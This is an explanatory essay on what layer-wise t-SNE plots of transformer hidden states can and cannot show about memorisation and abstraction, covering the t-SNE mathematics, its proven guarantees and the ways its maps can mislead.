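# What t-SNE plots of transformer layers can and cannot show about whether a network has learned generalisable abstractions

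## The plots and the claim they are asked to support

A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's large language models. It turns an input into lists of numbers and revises those lists through a stack of layers. Researchers often plot these numbers to see what happens along the way. A popular tool for this is t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding), which turns points with hundreds or thousands of coordinates into a flat map where close neighbours mostly stay close. A layer-wise plot is a row of these maps, one per layer, all for the same inputs.

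Suppose a researcher writes 600 short logic puzzles, 200 for each of three rules, and runs them through a trained transformer with twelve layers. After every layer, the researcher saves one list of numbers per puzzle, draws a t-SNE map of the 600 lists, and colours each dot by the rule its puzzle follows. At layer 1 the three colours are mixed together. They start to separate around layer 6, and by layer 12 they form three distinct clusters, one per colour. The researcher captions the figure "The network moves from memorising its inputs to reasoning about them abstractly."

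Captions of this kind appear in published papers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Drone Route Optimization in Post-Disaster Road Assessment* (2025) reports a transition from "memorizing" to "reasoning", but its plots show clusters dissolving with depth rather than forming. The colours there mark input settings, not rules, so the two kinds of plot can both be accurate. Still, if the same caption fits both patterns, most of its support must come from something other than the plot.

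People reach for these plots because test scores leave a gap. A network can answer correctly because it has stored the answer to something very similar, or because it has picked up a rule, and on a test that resembles the training data both can earn the same score. New inputs separate them. Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, use a task that shows how. The player sees one of four made-up words, such as "baf" or "teq", answers left or right, and wins $25 or $5 for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one. At some point, without notice, every correct answer flips. A player who stored four separate word-answer pairs has to relearn each word on its own. A player who has grasped that the whole set flips together needs a single error, and then gets the other words right before seeing them under the new regime. Right up to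 the flip, the two players can have identical scores. (The storing in this task happens within one running text and not in the network's weights, but the logic is the same.)

Networks with the same perfect score on one test can perform very differently on another. *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?* (2026) tests networks on grids of cells that update by local rules. Plain transformers with two, four, six and eight layers all score 100 at the level with a known rule, but on unseen worlds they score 25.8, 85.6, 37.3 and 52.7. Their scores on seen worlds are only slightly higher, so simple lookup of those worlds does not explain the failures. Nobody could have predicted this spread from the four scores of 100, which is why looking inside the networks is appealing.

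### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which for text are words or pieces of words. Each token gets a starting vector (a list of numbers) that encodes which token it is and its position in the input. The vector then passes through a series of blocks, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, number at 12 to 96 or more. A plot panel labelled "layer 6" normally refers to the sixth block.

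A block has two main parts. Attention mixes in information from the vectors of other tokens, and a feedforward network then processes each token's vector separately. Neither part overwrites the vector: each computes something from it and adds the result back. Leaving out some normalisation steps, a block takes the incoming vector $x_i$ of token $i$ and computes

$$a_i = x_i + \text{Attention}(x_i, \text{other tokens}), \qquad h_i = a_i + \text{Feedforward}(a_i).$$

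The outgoing vector $h_i$ is the hidden state of token $i$ after that layer, and it becomes the next layer's incoming vector. The running sum passed from layer to layer is the residual stream, which has the same length at every layer. In BERT, an early transformer, that length is 768 numbers per token in the smaller version and 1,024 in the larger, according to *VisBERT* (2020), an early tool for drawing hidden states layer by layer. Those 768 or 1,024 dimensions are the original space, which the map reduces to two.

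The imagined plot has one dot per puzzle, but a puzzle has many tokens, so researchers must choose how to represent each puzzle as a single vector. A common choice is the last token's hidden state, because in a model that processes text from left to right, only that state can draw on the whole puzzle. Another is the average over all tokens. "After layer 6" is also ambiguous, since ICLR Blogposts' *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* records six different points within every block. Two researchers with the same model and puzzles can therefore plot quite different vectors.

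### Memorisation, generalisation and abstraction

The word "memorisation" is a mess in this literature. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in deep learning*, find no widely adopted definition and note that many papers use the word for any learning or fitting at all. The sense that matters here is narrower: fitting training examples individually, in a way that does not carry over to new ones. The cleanest way to make this measurable, which Wei and colleagues credit to Feldman, is to leave an example out. Train the network many times with the example $(x_i, y_i)$ in the training data $D$, train it many times without, and compare how often it gets that example right:

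$$\text{mem}(x_i) = \Pr[f(x_i) = y_i \mid \text{trained on } D] - \Pr[f(x_i) = y_i \mid \text{trained on } D \text{ without } (x_i, y_i)].$$

A network may answer a puzzle correctly 95% of the time after training on it. If it would answer correctly 94% of the time without that training, it hardly memorised the puzzle, but if it would do so only 20% of the time, it did memorise it.

Generalisation is performance on unseen data, and a network can memorise and generalise at once. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) separate two quantities: the information a model holds about its particular dataset (memorisation) and the information it holds about the process that generated the data (generalisation). Wei and colleagues cite work in which memorising rare examples improves performance on similar rare cases. A caption that describes a network moving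 "from" memorisation "to" generalisation therefore assumes a trade-off that need not exist.

Abstraction describes what a network's hidden states look like, rather than what the network gets right. Ferry, Ching and Kawai (2023), in *Emergence and Function of Abstract Representations in Self-Supervised Transformers*, define an abstraction as a representation shared by inputs that have some meaningful feature in common but are otherwise distinct. For logic puzzles, that would be something in the hidden state that is the same for a puzzle about trains and a puzzle about cakes when both follow the same rule, and that still works for a puzzle about violins.

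Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, turn this into a number. Take images of red squares, red circles, blue squares and blue circles, and average the hidden states of each kind. The arrow from the average red circle to the average red square, $u_{\text{red}}$, is the direction of "square rather than circle" among red things, and $u_{\text{blue}}$ is the same for blue things. Abstraction is the cosine of the angle between them:

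$$\alpha = \frac{u_{\text{red}} \cdot u_{\text{blue}}}{\|u_{\text{red}}\| \, \|u_{\text{blue}}\|}.$$

At $\alpha = 1$ the arrows are parallel, and the network encodes shape in the same way whatever the colour. This matters in practice for probes, small classifiers that researchers train to read a property from hidden states. Yang and colleagues consider a probe that is trained to tell squares from circles on red images only, then tested on blue ones. They show that under mild assumptions its error rate is about $\Phi(-\alpha \|u_{\text{blue}}\| / 2\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the normal cumulative distribution function and $\sigma$ is the spread of the blue points along the probe's direction. The error rate is small when $\alpha$ is near 1 and the points in each cluster are close together. When $\alpha = 0$, it is $\Phi(0) = 1/2$, the same as guessing.

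In both cases the four kinds of image can form four tight, well-separated clouds. A t-SNE map would most likely show four clusters either way, because t-SNE tries to preserve which points are near each other, not the directions between clouds. So clustering does not establish abstraction. Ferry and colleagues point out that an abstraction can also be present without visible clusters, because it may occupy only a small part of the hidden state and be swamped by stronger sources of variation in the whole vector.

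Reasoning is a series of steps from question to answer, while a hidden state is a snapshot of one moment. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), hidden states for deductive, inductive and abductive problems form three clean clusters, and a probe separates them with 100% accuracy at layer 32. But the format of the tasks explains all of the separation, and the model's reasoning behaviour does not differ between the three. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), which follows reasoning and factual-recall questions through the layers of language models, rightly notes that observations of this type describe geometry at a given depth and do not justify conclusions about what the layer computes.

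### Across layers or across training

"Moves from memorising to abstraction" has two readings, and captions slide between them.

On one reading, the movement happens across the layers of a single trained network, and there is decent evidence for something like this. *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) follows grid puzzles through the language model Qwen3.5-27B. In early layers, the hidden states group mainly by the layout of the grid. Separation by layout then declines, while separation by the action that solves the puzzle rises from 61.6% to a peak of 73.4% at layer 39. Matching the puzzles on visual features removes much of the action effect in early and late layers but less of it in the middle layers, so the finding is more robust there. *A Modular Dataset to Demonstrate LLM Abstraction Capability* (2025) finds the same shift without any map. It compares identical lines of text from puzzles with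 different logic against different lines from puzzles with the same logic, using 10,000 pairs of each. At the embedding layer, only the identical lines correlate, while in layers 10 to 20 only the logically matching ones do.

On the other reading, the movement happens during training, as the weights change. Morris and colleagues find that language models memorise until they reach capacity, roughly 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models, and that memorisation then falls as generalisation begins. Models don't always follow this order. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026), a transformer trained on data with little variety shifts to memorising, but with enough variety it skips that phase and goes straight to the general solution. Abstraction does not have to grow steadily either. In an image network that Yang and colleagues trained, $\alpha$ rose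 and fell before levelling off well below 1.

A layer-wise plot of one trained network can only provide evidence about the first reading. The network's weights stay fixed while a puzzle passes through, so it learns nothing between layer 1 and layer 12. "Layer 2 memorises" also makes no sense under the leave-one-out definition, which compares whole networks from different training runs. A row of maps might support the claim that early layers mostly hold surface features, such as vocabulary or format, and later layers hold underlying features that the puzzles share. That claim is reasonable, but it is not about memorisation, since a network that had memorised all its training puzzles would also have early and late layers.

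If the claim is about what happens during training, supporting it requires saved copies of the network from different points in training and its scores on new inputs at each point. In *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026), classifiers can recover several relevant features of a number from the hidden states by step 2,000, with accuracies above 0.93, yet the model does not generalise until about step 44,000. Maps from step 10,000 could therefore look well organised while the model was still failing on new inputs, which is why the scores are essential.

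### Four claims inside the caption

Even after fixing the reading, the caption bundles together four claims, each of which takes more evidence than the one before.

1. On the map, the points group by label.
2. In the original space, the hidden states group by label.
3. The grouping carries over to new inputs and new conditions.
4. The model uses the grouping to produce its answers.

A t-SNE map bears directly only on claim 1. Testing claim 2 requires measurements on the full vectors, because reducing 768 dimensions to two always distorts something. Claim 3 requires inputs that differ from the originals in vocabulary, format and any other incidental feature that might have produced the clusters. To test claim 4, researchers have to change the hidden states while the model runs and check whether its answers change.

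Ferry and colleagues did all four on a small scale. Their transformers have three blocks and hidden states of 64 numbers, and they fill in hidden squares on boards that contain simple objects. A two-dimensional projection (by principal component analysis, a simpler method than t-SNE) showed pieces of the same object grouping together at the last attention step, and similarities in all 64 dimensions confirmed this grouping. A probe that learned to recognise each object from one version of it then classified held-out versions perfectly at the later attention steps. Ferry and colleagues explain that information a probe can read may still play no role in the computation. They therefore swapped the representation of one object for that of another inside the running network, tracked its predictions, and concluded that the network relies on these representations.

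*Spatial Induction Heads* (Kazemian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) appropriately uses t-SNE as an illustration rather than as its main evidence. The plots, of a two-layer transformer, show points clustering by output value after the second attention layer. The paper's argument rests on near-perfect accuracy on rules the model never saw in training, on probes trained and tested on separate rules, and on the drop in accuracy from blocking attention to the cells its theory identifies.

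The four claims are ordered by evidence, not logic. A model can use a feature that occupies only a few dimensions out of a thousand and does not show up on any map, so a row of maps without islands does not refute claim 4, just as a row with islands does not prove it.

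## How t-SNE turns hidden states into a map

*Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (van der Maaten and Hinton, 2008) describes an algorithm close to the t-SNE in use today. It takes a list of vectors, here the hidden states $x_1, \dots, x_n$ of $n$ puzzles after one layer, and gives each one a position $y_i$ on a flat map. To do this, it turns the distances between hidden states into a table of similarities, does the same for the distances on the map, and moves the dots until the second table resembles the first. The algorithm doesn't use the labels, which researchers add afterwards as colours. If the dots for one rule land together, the cause is therefore the hidden states or the algorithm, not the labels.

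### Neighbour probabilities in the original space

For each hidden state $x_i$, t-SNE centres a Gaussian (a bell curve) on it and gives every other hidden state $x_j$ a share in proportion to the height of the curve at that distance:

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\|x_i - x_j\|^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(-\|x_i - x_k\|^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}.$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the width of the curve. The shares add up to 1, so $p_{j|i}$ is the probability of picking $j$ if we choose one neighbour for $i$ at random, with close points much more likely to be chosen.

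Suppose one puzzle's hidden state has three others nearby, at squared distances 1, 4 and 9, and the rest are too far away to matter. With $\sigma_i = 1$, the heights of the curve are $e^{-0.5} = 0.607$, $e^{-2} = 0.135$ and $e^{-4.5} = 0.011$. They sum to 0.753, and dividing by the sum gives probabilities of about 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01. The third neighbour is three times as far away as the first, but its probability is about 55 times smaller.

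Perplexity measures how many neighbours the shares are effectively spread over. It is 2 to the power of the entropy:

$$\text{Perp}(P_i) = 2^{H(P_i)}, \qquad H(P_i) = -\sum_j p_{j|i} \log_2 p_{j|i}.$$

For the three shares above, the entropy is about 0.79 bits and the perplexity is about 1.7. That seems right for a point with one strong neighbour, one weak one and one that hardly counts. Widening the Gaussian evens out the shares and raises the perplexity:

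| Width $\sigma_i$ | Share at squared distance 1 | Share at 4 | Share at 9 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.000 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 2.8 |

The user chooses the perplexity. For each point, the algorithm searches for the width that produces that perplexity. In this example, a perplexity of 2 would need $\sigma_i \approx 1.16$. Van der Maaten and Hinton give 5 to 50 as typical values, and most implementations default to 30. At a perplexity of 30, the probability for a hidden state with only three close neighbours is still spread over roughly 30 points, so its Gaussian widens until it includes distant ones. At a perplexity of $n-1$, every other point gets the same probability and all information about distance is lost. Li and Mossel (2026) prove in *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* that the best-scoring map in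 that case puts every dot in the same spot.

Because each point has its own width, differences in density largely disappear at this step. If all the distances in the example doubled, $\sigma_i = 2$ would give the same shares of 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01. A tight group of hidden states and a loose one can therefore produce the same similarities, which is one reason the size of a cluster on the map is a poor guide to its real spread.

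The exact shape of the Gaussian doesn't matter much either. Böhm, Berens and Kobak (2020), in *Attraction-Repulsion Spectrum in Neighbor Embeddings*, replaced it with equal weights for each point's 15 nearest neighbours and zero for nearly all other points. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the map was almost identical to the default one. So the map depends mainly on which hidden states are neighbours, and much less on how close they are.

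The shares are also lopsided. A puzzle on the edge of a dense group may give its nearest neighbour a share of 0.81, while that neighbour, which has plenty of closer company, gives back only 0.05. To get one number per pair, t-SNE symmetrises them:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{p_{j|i} + p_{i|j}}{2n}.$$

With 600 puzzles, this pair gets $0.86/1200 \approx 0.0007$, and all the ordered pairs together sum to 1. Van der Maaten and Hinton chose this formula to handle outliers. With a single shared width, an outlier would have a tiny similarity to every other point, and its dot could sit almost anywhere without making the fit noticeably worse. With their formula, every point's similarities add up to more than $1/2n$, so even an outlier's position affects the fit.

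### Crowding and the heavy tail

On the map, t-SNE measures similarity with a different curve, the Student t-distribution with one degree of freedom. For each pair of dots it takes the height of this curve, $s_{ij}$, and divides it by the sum of the heights for all pairs:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + \|y_i - y_j\|^2}, \qquad q_{ij} = \frac{s_{ij}}{\sum_{k \neq l} s_{kl}}.$$

Its predecessor, SNE, used a Gaussian on the map as well, and suffered from what van der Maaten and Hinton call the crowding problem, which arises because a flat map has too little room. Doubling the radius of a ten-dimensional ball multiplies its volume by $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. If hidden states fill a ten-dimensional region evenly, then for every one within distance 1 of a given point, there are about 1,023 between distance 1 and distance 2. On the map, the ring between those distances has only three times the area of the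 inner disc. A map that places close neighbours accurately must therefore place moderately distant ones much too far away. Under SNE, each of these misplaced dots exerts a very small pull, but there are enough of them to squeeze the dots towards the centre and prevent gaps from forming between clusters.

The t-distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that it falls off slowly with distance. Leaving the normalising sums aside, one can work out which map distance $m$ has the same similarity as an original distance $d$ by solving $1/(1+m^2) = e^{-d^2/2}$. Original distances of 1, 2 and 3 become map distances of about 0.8, 2.5 and 9.4, and a distance of 4 becomes about 55. Close neighbours move slightly closer, while moderately distant points end up far away. (A real map has to compromise between all its pairs, so it never follows this conversion exactly.)

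This stretching solves the crowding problem and creates much of the white space on t-SNE maps. The amount of stretching is a design choice. *Heavy-Tailed Kernels Reveal a Finer Cluster Structure in T-SNE Visualisations* shows that even heavier tails can split a map into finer clusters that standard t-SNE does not show.

### Moving the dots

The mismatch between the two tables is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution stands in for another:

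$$C = \sum_{i \neq j} p_{ij} \log \frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}.$$

This cost treats the two possible kinds of mistake very differently. Take three hidden states in a row, A, B and C, with B close to both of the others. Say the original similarities are 0.49 for A–B, 0.49 for B–C and 0.02 for A–C. One bad map tears C away from B, so that its similarities are 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02. Its cost is

$$0.49 \ln\frac{0.49}{0.96} + 0.49 \ln\frac{0.49}{0.02} + 0.02 \ln\frac{0.02}{0.02} \approx 1.24.$$

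Another bad map places all three dots at equal distances, so A and C become false neighbours. Each pair has a similarity of 1/3, and the loss is only about 0.32. Missing a true neighbour produces nearly four times as much loss as adding a false one, because $p_{ij}$ multiplies each logarithm and is large only for true neighbours. A false neighbour raises the loss indirectly, by leaving less similarity for the true pairs.

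To reduce the cost, t-SNE uses gradient descent: it works out which direction of movement for each dot would raise the cost fastest, and moves the dot a small step the opposite way. The gradient is

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial y_i} = 4 \sum_{j} (p_{ij} - q_{ij}) \frac{y_i - y_j}{1 + \|y_i - y_j\|^2}.$$

This step pulls two dots together if they are too far apart for their similarity ($p_{ij} > q_{ij}$) and pushes them apart if they are too close. Van der Maaten and Hinton compare the dots to objects joined by springs. They note that t-SNE strongly repels dissimilar points that end up close together, which SNE barely did, so false neighbours are pushed apart somewhat even though they add little to the KL divergence that t-SNE minimises.

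In the original procedure, the dots start in a tiny random blob and move for 1,000 steps. Early on, a dot can be blocked by other dots from reaching the ones it belongs near. Early exaggeration addresses this by multiplying all the $p_{ij}$ by a constant during the first steps. Van der Maaten and Hinton used a factor of 4 for 50 steps, and current implementations typically use 12 for 250. The stronger attraction packs similar points into tight clumps with empty space around them, so the clumps can move past one another to better positions. The factor then returns to 1, and the clumps expand.

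The procedure finds a good arrangement, but not necessarily the best one. The forces can balance in many arrangements, and a different random start can lead to a different one. In *On the Abundance of Critical Points of the t-SNE Energy*, Haridas and Murray (2026) study data that look the same in every direction from the centre. Assuming two conjectures, they show that infinitely many distinct arrangements balance the forces, and some of their examples have clusters that the data lack.

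In practice, t-SNE can work very well. Van der Maaten and Hinton mapped 6,000 MNIST digits with a variant of t-SNE that uses all 60,000 images to compute the similarities. A classifier that gives each digit the label of its nearest neighbour had an error rate of 5.75% using all 784 pixel values and 5.13% using only the two map coordinates, so the map lost almost nothing needed to tell the digits apart.

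On a set of face photographs, t-SNE grouped most people's pictures together but split some people's ten pictures into two clusters, usually because the person had turned their head, changed their expression or put on glasses. Those pictures were also far apart in pixel space. Similarly, a map of hidden states can group puzzles by rule only if puzzles with the same rule are already neighbours in the original space.

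### PCA and UMAP

Principal component analysis (PCA) is much simpler. It finds the two perpendicular directions along which the hidden states vary most, and plots each hidden state's coordinates along them:

$$y_i = W^\top (x_i - \bar{x}),$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average hidden state and the two columns of $W$ are the directions. Because this is a fixed formula, a researcher can place new puzzles on an existing PCA map. Standard t-SNE has no such formula, since it fits positions only for the points it started with.

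PCA can plot distinct clusters on top of one another when there are many of them. Li and Mossel drew 100 points around each of ten equidistant centres in ten dimensions. By a quick calculation, two points from the same cluster are typically about 0.9 apart and two from different clusters about 1.7, so the clusters are quite distinct. But the centres spread equally over nine directions and a flat projection can keep only two, so the clusters overlap under PCA, while t-SNE separates them. The three logic rules avoid this problem because three centres always lie in a plane. PCA could still fail to separate them if something else, such as the length of the puzzles, varied more.

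A gap between two groups is easier to trust on a PCA map than on a t-SNE map. PCA projects the points onto a plane, which can shrink the distances between them but never stretch them. Unlike t-SNE, it therefore guarantees that the gap in the original space is at least as wide as the gap on the map.

UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) is more similar to t-SNE. It first links each point to its $k$ nearest neighbours, with weights that shrink with distance, and then lays out this network on the map using attraction and repulsion (McInnes, Healy and Melville, *UMAP*, 2018). The nearest neighbour always gets a weight of 1. For the example point above, with neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 3 and $k = 3$, the weights are 1, 0.41 and 0.17. The main settings are $k$, which has a similar effect to perplexity, and a minimum distance that controls how tightly the dots can pack.

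UMAP maps usually have more compact clusters and more white space than t-SNE maps. Böhm and colleagues traced this to a computational shortcut in which UMAP applies only a small random sample of the repulsive forces at each step. Running t-SNE on MNIST with attraction kept at about four times the normal strength gave a map much like UMAP's. Well-separated clusters in a UMAP plot therefore partly reflect the balance between attraction and repulsion, and finding them with t-SNE as well does not provide a second, independent piece of evidence.

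### What the proofs guarantee

Two theorems explain why t-SNE is so good at showing clusters that exist. Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, Provably*, proved that the dots of a cluster draw together exponentially fast during early exaggeration. The proof requires any two members of a cluster $\mathcal{C}$ to have a similarity of at least $1/(10n|\mathcal{C}|)$, a tenth of what they would have if every member divided its probability equally within the cluster. The exaggeration factor and step size must also suit the number of points, and the dots must start close together. How small the cluster gets depends on how similar its members are to points outside it. The theorem does not rule out two clusters landing on top of each other, although Linderman and Steinerberger consider this extremely unlikely from a random start.

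Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018) proved in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization* that the clusters also separate. In a map they call a full visualisation, every dot is at least twice as far from any dot in another cluster as from any dot in its own. t-SNE produces such a map with probability at least 0.99 over the random start if the data meet two conditions for some positive number $\gamma$. In these conditions, $b$ is a typical squared distance within a cluster.

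1. The clusters are round. No two members have a squared distance below $b/(1+\gamma)$, and each member has at least 51% of its cluster within a squared distance of $b$.
2. The clusters are well separated. Points in different clusters have a squared distance of at least $(1 + \gamma \log n)$ times the larger of their clusters' two $b$ values.

For 600 puzzles and $\gamma = 0.1$, the second condition requires squared distances between clusters to be at least $1.64b$. The distances themselves must then be about 28% longer than the typical distance within a cluster, which is not a huge gap. The first condition is more of a problem because it rules out near-duplicates, and two logic puzzles that differ only in a name may well have nearly identical hidden states.

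t-SNE can separate round Gaussian clouds whose centres are much closer together than the clouds are wide. In $d$ dimensions, the centres need to be only about $d^{1/4}$ apart, ignoring constants and logarithms, while each cloud has a radius of about $d^{1/2}$. With 768 dimensions, the distance is roughly 5 and the radius roughly 28.

The guarantee has limits that matter for a typical layer-wise plot. It requires an exaggeration factor far above $k^2\sqrt{n}\log n$, where $k$ is now the number of clusters, and far below $n$. For three clusters of puzzles and $n = 600$, the lower bound is about 1,400 and the upper bound is 600, so no factor qualifies. t-SNE may still work on 600 puzzles, but the proof does not cover them because it applies to large datasets. The theorem also needs a factor that grows with the dataset, as Li and Mossel point out, whereas the usual factor is 12 whatever the size.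 Linderman and Steinerberger's conditions are easier to meet and cover the standard settings for medium-sized datasets of up to roughly 20,000 points.

Both proofs also describe the map at the end of early exaggeration, not the finished map. Whether this matters seems to depend on the data. Linderman and Steinerberger found that early exaggeration did essentially all of the clustering on MNIST digits, and the remaining steps rearranged the result. Li and Mossel found that the map of points on high-dimensional spheres changed significantly after early exaggeration.

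The most important limit of both theorems is that they show only that if the hidden states form round, well-separated clusters, the map will show them. A researcher looking at three islands at layer 12 needs the converse, that islands on the map imply clusters in the hidden states, and neither theorem provides it. Linderman and Steinerberger come closest by arguing that the number of separate clusters on the map is a lower bound on the number in the data. But they assume that the data are clustered, which is what the researcher is trying to find out.

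Where the guarantee applies, it is more useful for interpreting the jumbled panel at layer 1 than the tidy one at layer 12. If the hidden states at layer 1 had formed clusters as clean as the guarantee requires, the map would almost certainly have shown them, so a jumble is evidence that they did not. We can't infer clean clusters from the islands at layer 12 in the same way, because *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) shows that hidden states with almost no separation can produce the same islands as hidden states with a lot.

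## What a t-SNE map can invent, exaggerate or hide

Suppose a set of hidden states forms two groups, with a squared distance of 1 between any two states in the same group and 4 between any two in different groups. Adding 100 to every squared distance makes all the states almost equally far apart, but t-SNE still draws exactly the same map. Bergam and colleagues call this property additive invariance and build their main results on it.

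### Adding a constant to every squared distance

The proof is short. Write $d_{ij}$ for the distance between hidden states $i$ and $j$, and add $C$ to each squared distance in the formula for the neighbour probabilities:

$$\frac{e^{-(d_{ij}^2 + C)/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{-(d_{ik}^2 + C)/2\sigma_i^2}} = \frac{e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}\, e^{-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2} \sum_{k \neq i} e^{-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2}} = p_{j|i}.$$

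The factor $e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}$ cancels, so for any given width the probabilities and their perplexity don't change. The algorithm therefore picks the same widths and computes the same table of similarities. It moves the dots using only that table, so two runs with the same starting positions give the same map. Multiplying all the distances by a constant makes no difference either, because the widths scale by the same constant.

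The silhouette score shows how much separation has gone. For each point, let $a$ be the average distance to the rest of its own group and $b$ the average distance to the nearest other group. The point's score is $(b - a)/\max(a, b)$, and the score of the whole dataset is the average over its points. In the example, $a = 1$ and $b = 2$, which gives 0.5. After adding 100, $a = \sqrt{101}$ and $b = \sqrt{104}$, and the score falls to about 0.015. The last column below gives the height of the Gaussian at a same-group neighbour divided by its height at a point from the other group, for a width of 1:

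| Added constant | Distance within groups | Distance between groups | Silhouette score | Ratio of heights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 3.32 | 3.74 | 0.11 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 10.05 | 10.20 | 0.015 | 4.5 |
| 1,000 | 31.64 | 31.69 | 0.0015 | 4.5 |

Hidden states with these distances are easy to construct. Each puzzle gets an extra coordinate of its own, which is $\sqrt{50}$ for that puzzle and zero for all the others. Any two puzzles then differ in two of the new coordinates, which adds $50 + 50 = 100$ to their squared distance. Any set of points fits into one dimension fewer than the number of points, so 600 puzzles need at most 599 dimensions, and the smaller BERT has 768.

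For hidden states, each of these extra coordinates can naturally be interpreted as something unique to a single puzzle, such as its names and wording. In the original example, with two large groups of equal size, group membership accounts for 60% of the variance. After adding 100, it accounts for about 1.5%. So a layer whose hidden states contain little besides the rule can have the same map as a layer whose hidden states consist almost entirely of details about individual puzzles. This is a serious problem if the figure is meant to show a network moving from individual inputs to abstraction.

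Bergam and colleagues prove that the example generalises. For any grouped dataset, there is another with the same maps and a silhouette score smaller by any factor you like. They also construct a perfectly clustered map, with a silhouette score of 1, and show that for any score between 0 and 1, some dataset with that score has this as its best possible map. They then tested the idea on real data by building an "impostor" of a dataset of 2,638 blood cells. The impostor had far weaker clusters, but its t-SNE map was practically indistinguishable from the original's. Reducing the data with PCA before running t-SNE, as many researchers do, breaks the exact invariance, but the team still found datasets with similar maps and very different silhouette scores.

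Adding the constant preserves the order of the distances, so every hidden state keeps the same nearest neighbour, second-nearest neighbour and so on. The two groups in the example are therefore real, and a method that uses only neighbours would find them in the impostor too. The map cannot show whether the difference between the groups dominates the hidden states or is barely present in them.

### Patterns in nearly equidistant data

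Bergam and colleagues prove that every map t-SNE can produce for a given number of points and perplexity can come from a dataset whose squared distances are all within 1% of each other, which nobody would call clustered. This follows from the two invariances, because the data behind any map can be changed in two steps without changing the map. Shrinking the data makes the differences between the distances tiny, and adding a constant then brings all the squared distances close to 1.

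Two almost identical datasets can produce completely different t-SNE maps. One demonstration took 200 equidistant points and changed the distances between them by no more than about 1% in several different ways, and the resulting maps looked nothing alike. If a layer-wise plot shows mixed points at layer 5 and separate clusters at layer 6, the difference could in principle come from a very small change in the hidden states. However, the changes in the demonstration were carefully chosen, and one like them is unlikely to occur by chance in a real layer unless the hidden states are already close to equidistant.

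t-SNE can produce clumps from random noise. *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson, 2016) maps 500 points drawn from a single Gaussian cloud in 100 dimensions, and at a perplexity of 2 the map shows dramatic clumps. The original points are nearly equidistant. Typical distances between them are about 14, give or take 1, so a point's two nearest neighbours are barely closer than dozens of others. A perplexity of 2 still puts nearly all of the point's probability on a couple of neighbours, and t-SNE pulls those neighbours towards it on the map.

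At a perplexity of 30, the clumps disappeared, leaving an evenly filled disc. The team consider this more accurate than any linear projection, because points in a high-dimensional Gaussian cloud are spaced roughly evenly. But the same mechanism still operates. Li and Mossel point out that even at a perplexity of 30, the widths shrink until small differences in distance matter if there are many more than 30 points and they are all nearly equidistant.

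Labels help to distinguish real structure from patterns in noise. t-SNE never uses them, so clumps that arise by chance should contain a mixture of colours. With three equally common labels, a clump of five dots still has about a 1 in 81 chance of being a single colour, and a map at perplexity 2 contains many small clumps, so a few may be one colour by chance. An island of 200 dots that all share one colour would almost never arise that way. The imagined researcher's three islands at layer 12 are therefore good evidence that the hidden states carry some information that correlates with the rule. They are poor evidence of how much, and they can't show whether that information is the rule itself or, say, a phrase that occurs only in puzzles of that type.

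### Sizes, gaps and continuous variation

Wattenberg and colleagues also mapped two clusters, one ten times as spread out as the other. They appeared about the same size on the map because t-SNE sets a separate neighbourhood width for each point, which evens out differences in density. A cluster that looks tighter from one layer to the next is therefore not evidence that its hidden states have become more alike.

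The gaps between islands can also mislead. Another demonstration used three clusters of 50 points, with one pair five times as far apart as another. The map showed this fairly well at a perplexity of 50, but at lower values the clusters looked equidistant. When each cluster had 200 points, none of the perplexities the team tried reproduced the distances well. So if the islands for two logic rules sit side by side and the third is far away, that does not show that the network treats the first two as similar.

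t-SNE can also cut continuous structures into pieces. The team ran it five times on a trefoil knot, a single closed loop in three dimensions, with a perplexity of 2. Two runs produced a circle, and the other three broke the loop in different places. (At a perplexity of 50, all five runs agreed.)

*Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025) shows that the same problem can occur with real data. When 20,300 cells from lab-grown brain tissue were mapped at ages from 0 to 120 days, two methods that emphasise continuous variation showed a path from young cells to old ones, but UMAP and especially t-SNE showed separate clusters. In the paper's human genetics data, a child whose parents come from different continents may appear inside one parent's cluster, although a position between the two would be more accurate. A puzzle that mixes two rules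 could likewise end up inside one rule's cluster. The map would then suggest that the network sorts puzzles into distinct types when the hidden states actually vary by degree.

Even when t-SNE shows the right clusters, the arrangement of dots within them can be meaningless. Li and Mossel placed 1,000 points on two opposite caps of a sphere in 20 dimensions. t-SNE separated the caps cleanly, but within each cluster, neighbouring dots often represented points that were not at all close on the sphere. They also prove that when a large number of points are spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, any flat map, whatever the method, places nearly every dot very close to another that is far from it in the original space.

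### Clusters and outliers that disappear

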